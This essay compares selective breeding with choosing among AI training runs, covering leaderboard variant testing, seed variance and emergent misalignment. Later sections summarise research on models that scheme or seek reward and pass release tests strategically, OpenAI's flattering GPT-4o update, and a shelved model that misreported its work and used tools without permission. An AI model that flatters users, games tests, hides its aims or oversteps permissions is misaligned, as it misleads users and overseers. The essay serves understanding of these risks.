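The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The response, R, is how far their offspring exceed that average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. If the chosen sheep grow 1 kilogram more wool than the flock's average and the heritability is 0.3, their lambs will grow about 0.3 kilograms more than that average. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like good pasture, which lambs don't inherit.

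A new training run's traits depend on what the developers carry forward from earlier runs. If they continue from the winning checkpoint, the new runs start with all of its weights and therefore its full tendency to flatter, though later training may weaken that tendency.

Developers may instead carry forward only the *recipe* (the data, reward and hyperparameters) and train again from scratch. The new runs then reproduce whatever the recipe caused and lose whatever the random seed caused. If recipes and seeds each account for half of the link between score and flattery, each round passes on a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.75. After five rounds, the winner would be about 2.2 standard deviations more flattering than the original average. This is the sum of four inherited shifts of 0.37 and the full 0.75 from the final round, because the company releases the last winner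 itself rather than a model retrained from its recipe.

A team can estimate how heritable a winning run's lead is by rerunning its recipe with several new seeds. If most of the lead disappears, the winner was mainly lucky, and adopting its recipe will change little. This check is expensive for a large model, and it wouldn't detect habits that pass through training data the previous model wrote.

The remaining assumption is that variation is renewed, and breeders can run short of it. Darwin quotes a remark that the sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never improve, because they belonged to poor people and were mostly in small lots. Nurserymen with large stocks often produced new varieties. Developers can create more variation whenever they like by changing the settings. But once every run scores close to the maximum on a test, the remaining differences in score are mostly noise, and keeping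 the run with the luckiest score doesn't shift any other trait.

### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a ranking that companies care about a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many model variants privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images, and 10 from Google over three months.

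Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, a competitor of these companies, write that developers usually finish with several candidates that have different strengths but are similar overall. Such tests can therefore affect more than publicity, because a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which candidate becomes the official model.

The winner's lead can come from luck in the voting or from real differences between the variants. To measure luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap. It estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

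LMArena also criticises a simulation in which testing more variants produced much larger gains, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the expected lead of the best of 27 variants is about twice the standard deviation of their scores, so nobody can use a simulation to estimate the lead without knowing the real spread.

LMArena defends the ranking by arguing that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. "Better" here means that voters prefer it. This defence makes the correlated shift more of a concern. Luck would raise a variant's score without changing how the model behaves, but if the gains are real, a company that keeps the winner also keeps whatever won the votes, along with anything linked to it. Two different versions of another model from Singh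 and colleagues scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That looks more like a real difference, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

Meta certainly aimed at votes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that the version without this customisation did much worse on the site. Meta therefore selected or trained for votes methodically, but it may have unconsciously favoured the traits that voters happen to like.

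The evidence doesn't establish how Meta chose among its variants, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' private scores. They also didn't compare how much the variants flattered people. Meta customised the model to please voters, so the inner loop may have shaped it more than the choice among 27 candidates did.

### The tame foxes and their critics

For decades, a Russian experiment seemed to be the best demonstration of a correlated shift. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, only foxes friendly towards an experimenter could breed, about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, this is slightly weaker selection than keeping the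 best of twenty.

The foxes became tame, and many also had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, although Belyaev hadn't selected for these. Fodor used the ears, tails and fur as examples of traits that "free-ride" on selection for something else.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes back to eastern Canada. According to Gizmodo's account of the paper, breeders there had been selecting foxes for both appearance and behaviour since the late nineteenth century. Some of the supposedly accidental traits may therefore have been present before Belyaev started. Genetic research that the University of Illinois reported in 2024 also found that his foxes had much the same origins as other farmed foxes.

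Other critics dispute the explanation even for the traits that are real. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared changes in domestic animals to disrupted reproduction instead of selection for tameness. The experiment remains good evidence that selection can make foxes tame quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that floppy ears came with tameness.

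A laboratory whose model flatters people may have selected for flattery unconsciously, or the base model may already have had the trait and every run inherited it. Developers can save the runs they discard, so the laboratory can test them to find out. If the discarded runs flatter people just as much, choosing among the runs didn't cause the flattery.

### Is breeding a good analogy for training?

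In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, yet it produced people who use contraception. They argue that training a model towards a goal likewise won't reliably produce a model that has that goal.

Some critics replied in 2026 that selective breeding is a better analogy. Developers choose the data and the rewards, much as breeders choose which traits to favour and what conditions their animals live in. People bred dogs to get along with people, and most dogs do. The critics add that gradient descent is more precise than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variation, while the algorithm calculates how to adjust every weight.

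The breeding analogy fits the outer loop well. Developers, like breeders and unlike natural selection, have purposes, can inspect the results, and can change what they select for if they dislike what they get. The analogy fits the inner loop less well, because the algorithm changes one model step by step, which is more like training a single dog than breeding a thousand. The algorithm's precision also helps only to the extent that the reward matches what developers want. If raters prefer compliments, a more precise algorithm will produce a flattering model sooner.

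Breeding is a less reassuring precedent than these critics suggest. People bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Nobody wanted that result, but breeders continued for generations after it was obvious because buyers and judges rewarded the look.

Friendliness was also unusually easy to select for, because owners lived with their dogs and saw how they behaved every day. Developers can similarly watch a model's ordinary conversations, but they have far less opportunity to see what it would do in a rare situation, such as finding a password it isn't supposed to use. Breeders' success with dogs is therefore little reason to expect that selection has made models behave well in those situations.

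## How much can choosing among runs shape a model?

Developers rule out far more possible models when they choose the objective and data before training than when they choose among finished runs. But the final choice can still determine whether the released model has an important trait, if the runs differ in that trait and someone tests for it.

### Counting what a choice conveys

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how strongly a process selects in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome from best to worst, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. Then

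bits of selection = log₂(1 ÷ that fraction).

Selection can be measured in bits, and each bit halves the possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so this counts as 2 bits of optimisation. A team that keeps the best of twenty runs selects with log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. Its choice can convey no more than that, and if luck affects the scores, some of those bits select for luck.

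Each extra bit of selection requires twice as many runs. Choosing among Meta's 27 private variants provided at most 4.8 bits, while a thousand runs would provide 10 and a million would provide 20. The quality of the best run rises even more slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand runs scores 3.24 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.87 for the best of twenty, so fifty times as much computation makes the lead only about 1.7 times as large.

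*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* makes a similar point about hiring. An employer can look for people who already have the skills a job needs or train people who don't, but looking gets much harder as the number of skills grows. Likewise, if a laboratory wants a run in the top tenth for each of five unrelated traits, only one run in 100,000 qualifies.

Selecting in rounds is much more efficient than selecting once. Five rounds of twenty runs, with each round starting from the previous winner, allow up to 21.6 bits of selection. A single round would need 3.2 million runs to allow as much, instead of a hundred. This works only if each round keeps the previous round's gains and the new runs still vary.

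Writing a training recipe conveys more information than choosing among runs. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) estimated how long a message an expert would need to reproduce a model if the expert had been asleep since the test set was created. For two well-known image classifiers, the estimates ranged from 362 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the expert already knew about an earlier classifier. The message leaves out the training images, which the expert can look up, and the weights, because the expert would start from different random numbers and end up with different weights that work about as well.

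Matching even the shortest of these messages by choosing among runs would take about 2³⁶² runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A longer document, such as a 500-word page of instructions for raters, contains about 5,000 bits at 10 bits per word, one of the rates that Arora and Zhang used.

The inner loop handles much more information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that every token can provide information in supervised learning, while each answer in reinforcement learning provides only about one bit, such as whether it was right. One of the company's mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, or about 5.3 million bits. For pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4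 at about a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens of text. Those weights could store about 30 trillion bits, or about 3 bits per token.

These figures measure different things (the length of a message, the size of a training signal, the capacity of a model), so dividing one by another doesn't give a share of influence. But the gaps between them are so large that their ranking is hardly in doubt.

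### Why a few bits can settle an important trait

The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it takes one bit, the same as choosing between two shades of grey for a company's logo.

Suppose half of a laboratory's runs produce a model that lies about its mistakes, and half produce one that admits them. Choosing a model that admits them takes one bit of selection. In general, if a share p of runs have a trait, selecting for it takes log₂(1/p) bits and an average of 1/p runs. A trait found in one run in twenty takes 4.3 bits. If no run has the trait, selection can't produce it, however many runs there are.

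Something similar may explain why reinforcement learning works so well on so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, although each long answer yields only a single score. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits in these scores all concern success at the task. Pretraining supplies vastly more bits, but most of them concern the next word in texts that have little to do with the task. Because reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, it can sharpen what a model can nearly do already but can't teach it a language from scratch. Choosing among runs is even more limited, because it doesn't change any of the models it chooses from.

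How much selection can achieve therefore depends on how much the runs differ.

### One recipe, many models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, a hundred times to see whether it would learn the same thing each time. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of one small added component.

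On a standard test, all hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The worst models seemed to predict that a sentence follows whenever it reuses the same words, a shortcut that usually works on the standard test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work showing that models using the shortcut and models using grammar have weights in separate low-loss regions.

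A team using only the standard test would have had little basis for choosing between these solutions. Testing the models on a few hundred swapped sentences could have ruled out the worst ones immediately, but the team still couldn't have done better than 66.2%, the highest score among the hundred runs.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently once people use them. They looked for this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, and found it in all four. They retrained models with arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed, and gave each version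 a *stress test*, which probes behaviour that the ordinary evaluation misses. A stress test might compare results for different groups of patients, use blurred photographs, or change a detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does.

Underspecification differs from faults that the data encourages. For example, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so a model that used it scored better, and retraining with a new seed would probably produce another model that used it. The developers would do better to change the pictures than to discard runs. When the data leaves a trait open, some runs will have it and others won't, so choosing among them can help.

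### Do large language models vary as much?

BERT is tiny by today's standards, and there is some evidence that larger models vary less. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two small Qwen2.5 language models, randomized their final layers with 80 different seeds, and trained them again on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the versions with half a billion weights split into a group that scored near zero, because it never learned to answer in the required format, and a group that scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion weights learned the format. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike again across seeds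 late in training, while those of the smallest models never did.

Seeds may still matter in large models. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's chance of learning a given skill rises gradually with its size. If so, a bigger model will reliably learn what a smaller one learned by luck, but luck could still decide whether it learns the hardest skills within its reach. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that abilities also appear suddenly and at random during a run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model differed only in their seed, yet their results varied by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, but with only three runs, the true figure could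 plausibly be anything from 2.3 to 27.7.

Those results concern skills. For dispositions, the most useful evidence comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which studies *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as writing code with security holes, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In one test, the model had to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone it trusted betrayed it. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

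Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. These counts probably overstate the importance of the seeds, because they depend on which results were statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost about 1 point on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 2 points with the other, but only the second loss was significant. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a more modest effect in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case, so choosing a different seed would not have prevented the harm.

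Choosing among checkpoints worked better. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight per run, so choosing one took only about 3 bits. They found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became generally misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment.

Choosing among checkpoints didn't work when the trait and the task were too closely connected. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no checkpoint combined 90% of that skill with good scores on the alignment test. Even a checkpoint that passes may be less safe than it looks. Under hostile prompting, the early checkpoint of one large Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained version.

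In other cases, there was no clearly better run to choose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and didn't find a convincing one.

A team that chooses among runs can also end up selecting for noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned a version of BERT 1,000 times. The top 15% of seeds on one set of questions beat the average by 0.09 percentage points on a second set, so almost all of their lead on the first set was luck. A larger version of BERT differed much more between runs, and the differences carried over better from one set to the other.

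### Discarding models that fail or training them to pass

Suppose a laboratory has a list of training ideas, and one in ten of them produces an aligned model. It also has a test that is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Researchers debated this example in 2025 because the result seems to depend heavily on when the laboratory uses the test.

The laboratory could save the test for the end of training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass would be aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the laboratory would have to train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes. About 2.5 bits of selection would have raised its chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%.

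The laboratory could instead put the test into the training objective, so that the inner loop penalises failure. The example assumes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned and passes. Gradient descent would probably make the small change needed to pass and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would then pass, but still only about 10% would be aligned. This is a plausible guess rather than a theorem, because the result depends on the path that training takes.

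One comparison for this argument is with a donor who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, those who can translate it probably speak French. But if she first puts up a poster with the sentence on it, people will look up the translation, and she will learn nothing about their French.

If the laboratory added a second test whose errors were independent of the first's, 81 of the 100 aligned models and 9 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass both. A model that passed both would be aligned 90% of the time, and the laboratory would need about 11 attempts to get one. Real tests often make the same errors, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

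### How far does the example hold?

The benefit of discarding models that fail a test depends on how common aligned models are and how well the test identifies them. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Discarding failures therefore offers little reassurance to someone who thinks that aligned models are very rare or that good tests are very hard to build.

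Training ideas are also likely to succeed or fail together, since the same few people come up with them and they all rely on similar models and data. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that a fifth of the ideas work, or so hard that none do. On average, one idea in ten still works. But if the laboratory keeps trying until a model passes, it gets an aligned model 69% of the time in the easy case and never in the hard one, or about 35% of the time overall. A long series of failures should also make the laboratory doubt the model that eventually passes. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, that model has only a 21% chance of being aligned.

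Developers usually look at what scored well and try something similar, rather than picking ideas at random from a list, which makes the outer loop more like training on the test. Arora and Zhang give formulas for one part of this problem, the gap between a model's score on a test and its performance on all possible questions of the same kind. If a team designs t models before testing any of them on N questions, the largest gap grows roughly as √(log t ÷ N). If each design can depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow as √(t ÷ N) in the worst case. With 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, and ignoring constants, the gap is about 3 percentage points in the first case and about 30 in the second.

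In practice, the worst case seems to be rare. Arora and Zhang cite an analysis of a hundred machine learning competitions that used fresh questions to check for this kind of overfitting and found little of it. They attribute this to people's recipes being short, which leaves little room for information about a particular test. This is reassuring if the worry is that a model scores well only because of which questions were chosen, but it doesn't help if a model answers every possible test question well and misbehaves when it has real power.

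Others replied to the example that it is sometimes better to train on the test. Their argument uses the same rule of probability:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may make the two pass rates equal, so that passing is no evidence of alignment. But if training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the laboratory does better than the 50% it gets by discarding failures. Training on the test is the better choice if it improves the models by more than it weakens the test.

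This is more likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fool a test and its character may still be easy to shape. It is also more attractive when each run costs so much that the laboratory can't afford to throw five away. But the test could become worse than useless if developers penalise a model for admitting mistakes, because a mostly honest model with a few faults will then score worse than a dishonest one that hides them. A cheaper plan is to use good tests on small trial runs and drop the ideas that produce bad models before the expensive run begins.

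The reply weakens the case for the rule that developers should never train on an alignment test. Developers still have a reason to keep at least one good test out of training, because a laboratory that has trained on all its tests has no independent way to check whether the training worked.

### Models that behave well in order to be released

So far, misaligned models have passed tests only by accident or because training taught them to. A capable model might also pass because it understands that developers are deciding whether to release it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, examines how release decisions affect such models.

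Mallen and Shlegeris start with *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that influence what it does. One pattern might make a robot grab rubbish whenever it sees some. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour. One can therefore predict what a released model will be like by asking which patterns cause behaviour that helps those same patterns survive until release. Mallen and Shlegeris call some of these patterns motivations, but they use the word only to predict behaviour and don't claim that the model contains anything like a human desire.

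Consider a coding model whose reward depends on passing automatic checks and on a score from a reward model. If its developers released it straight after training, several very different motivations would serve equally well:

- A *reward-seeker* tries to get a high reward for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only after release, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be released.
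- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower habits, such as passing checks in one setting and pleasing the reader in another, which together happen to earn a high reward.

A model that does what its developers intended may do worse than all of these. For example, if a check contains an error, the honest answer fails it.

Developers test models and adjust the training before release, which Mallen and Shlegeris call *developer iteration*. They can run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer and reveals itself, and the developers retrain or discard it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because accepting would ruin its chance of being released. So does an *influence-seeker*, which wants to stay in use for its own sake.

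To illustrate how this could affect the models that get through, suppose 10% of candidates are aligned, 10% are strategic, meaning they behave well in order to be released, and 80% are plainly faulty.

| Kind of model | Out of 1,000 | Pass rate | Number that pass | Share of those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 100 | 90% | 90 | 40% |
| Strategic | 100 | 95% | 95 | 42% |
| Plainly faulty | 800 | 5% | 40 | 18% |

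Here the test removes 95% of the faulty models and makes an aligned model four times as likely. It also makes a strategic model slightly more than four times as likely, and strategic models become the largest group.

Repeating the same kind of test wouldn't solve this. If all the models that passed took a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the faulty ones would nearly disappear, but 47% of the remaining models would be aligned and 52% strategic. More rounds would gradually lower the aligned share, because strategic models pass slightly more often than aligned ones. A test helps only if strategic models do worse on it than aligned ones. If half of the strategic models passed the second test and the other pass rates stayed the same, 62% of the remaining models would be aligned.

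Methods that examine a model's internal computations might provide such a test. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a model has less control over how its computations look than over what it writes. They add that these methods may be unreliable for other reasons.

The result in this example depends heavily on the 10% figure for strategic models, and nobody knows the real number. If it were 1%, with the difference added to the faulty group, strategic models would make up only about 7% of those that passed. Schemers may also mistake a staged opportunity for a real one and get caught, or take risks for their long-term goals that a model interested only in release would avoid. On the other hand, if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may teach it to recognise tests and behave well during them, which is the problem the tests are meant to detect. Mallen and Shlegeris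 think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their model deliberately simplifies how motivations form by mostly treating selection as if only the end result counted. The order of events may matter too. An AI that gets caught cheating early in training may never try a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward. Habits from pretraining can also survive because training never goes far enough to replace them. Mallen and Shlegeris expect these starting tendencies to matter along with selection, so their argument doesn't imply that every capable AI will become a reward-seeker or a schemer.

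A clarification from May 2026 adds that the model leaves out what an AI system might come to want by thinking about its own goals, and that this could be the main source of its motivations. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another after release, through shared memory and messages, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone can't explain. Choosing among runs wouldn't prevent such changes, because they would happen after the developers had chosen.

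## What is the lab with its training runs aiming at?

When a laboratory keeps one training run and discards nineteen, it must prefer something about the one it keeps. There are three main accounts of what a laboratory and its training runs are aiming at. The aim may be what the developers intend, such as an honest and useful assistant. It may be whatever raises the laboratory's metrics, which include training rewards, test scores and usage figures. Or it may be whatever attracts customers and investment.

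Usually all three of these aims favour the same choice. If a new model writes better code, the developers are pleased, its coding scores rise and more companies subscribe. Even a hundred releases like that wouldn't show which of the three the lab was aiming at. The informative cases are those where the lab can get one only by giving up another.

### What each account predicts

| Conflict | If the aim is what developers intend | If the aim is the metrics | If the aim is what the market pays for |
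| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A candidate has the best scores, but staff think its character is wrong | Withhold it | Release it | Release it if customers will like it |
| A released model keeps its high scores but drives customers away | Keep it if it behaves as intended | Keep it | Withdraw it |
| A released model is popular but breaks the laboratory's own rules for its behaviour | Withdraw it | Keep it unless a score falls | Keep it |

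"What developers intend" here means how they want the model to behave. If it included wanting the company to grow, every commercial decision would count as evidence for it.

The predictions also depend on what the laboratory believes. If its managers think people prefer whichever model helps them most, they will release the most popular candidate even if they only want to help. To identify their goal, an observer has to see what they do after they learn that this belief is wrong. Managers who wanted to help will stop relying on popularity, while those who wanted popularity for its own sake have no reason to change anything.

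The same goes for other metrics. If a lab replaces a test after learning that models can pass it in some useless way, it was probably using the test as a proxy. The inner loop never replaces its reward, so the metrics account is right about the algorithm, whether or not it is right about the lab.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented conflict happened at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously, for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The article describes how the company chose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

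Engineers made many versions of the model, with slightly different recipes meant to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions and the company compares the results. Employees came to call the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

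In the last check, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting the rollout on April 24 and finishing it on April 25.

Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed opening a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, known as GG, which took about 24 hours.

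The flattery came at least partly from the inner loop. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain it more simply, saying that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

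The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this because its measures also included thumbs-up ratings, and a held-out evaluation can't reveal a fault that it shares with the reward. The algorithm trained the model to please users, and the company then chose among the resulting models partly by how much they pleased users.

### Did anyone flag the flattery?

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to win their approval. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

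Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test results left out the Slack discussion. The difference still matters for working out what the company was aiming at. If the people who approved the launch had read the channel, they knowingly chose a popular model with a fault over one without it. If they had heard only that the model felt off, they trusted a measurement over a vague impression, which is often sensible.

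OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and that none of its launch tests measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A company that knows about a problem and doesn't measure it probably thinks other things are more urgent. This is weak evidence, though, because every lab knows about more problems than it has tests for.

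### What the launch and the rollback show

The launch fits the metrics account best. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because users had responded well in the trial. The market account also predicts the launch, since people who return every day are likely to become paying customers.

The account based on intentions can explain the launch as a mistake about how to get what the managers intended, if they sincerely took users' approval as a sign that HH was helping them. OpenAI says it treats its evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is. Without such a mistake, the launch seems to conflict with the account, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly rules out sycophancy. Fortune quotes its statement that the assistant exists "to help the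 user, not flatter them".

OpenAI's response partly supports that reading. Once it recognised the flattery, it withdrew the model within days and changed how it chose models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the longer account that followed, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI would have had no reason to make that rule if it valued A/B results for their own sake.

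The rollback is much less useful for telling whether OpenAI was acting on its intentions or responding to the market. HH broke the Model Spec, but it also embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and the company's most vocal users hated it. Either would explain the withdrawal. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives usage figures for that weekend, which might have helped, because withdrawing a model while its daily use was climbing would have been a commercial sacrifice.

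OpenAI's choice to replace HH with GG is more revealing, because GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the company was willing to give up HH's popularity to reduce flattery, but not those gains. This looks like a trade-off between several things it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with a firm rule against flattery.

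### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could choose a friendlier personality.

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who had access to it, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

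This is the clearest evidence that usage had become a goal inside the company. It doesn't show that OpenAI was willing to reach that goal through flattery, because a faster or more accurate chatbot would also attract users. A spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful.

One way to test that explanation is to look at heavy ChatGPT users. OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so their coming back is a doubtful sign that they benefit. OpenAI has since made ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions, which suggests that it isn't trying to maximise time spent. But the reminders do little to hinder the memo's target, which was for daily users, because someone who chats for ten minutes counts the same as someone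 who chats for five hours.

In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reports that he called it a critical time for ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve it. Advertising would have brought in money sooner, so the company put protecting its position with users ahead of immediate revenue, presumably because it expected them to be worth more later. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". The same kind of information had helped to produce HH, although a company can learn from its users' reactions without rewarding flattery.

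OpenAI has also held back a feature some customers wanted. In October 2025 it planned to let adult users have erotic conversations. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company halted the project indefinitely in March 2026, saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. It was also cutting back on side projects, so caution may not have been the only reason.

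### A standard that beat a release date

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a decision similar to the one in April 2025, but this time it cancelled the release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had been days or weeks away from launching GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

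In the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model had improved on measures such as laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar". She describes that bar as extremely high for models the company ships.

The decision had a commercial cost. It came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response. He expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way to make the technology sound powerful, but he points to signs that talk of safety problems was putting investors off, and OpenAI is unlikely to have missed them.

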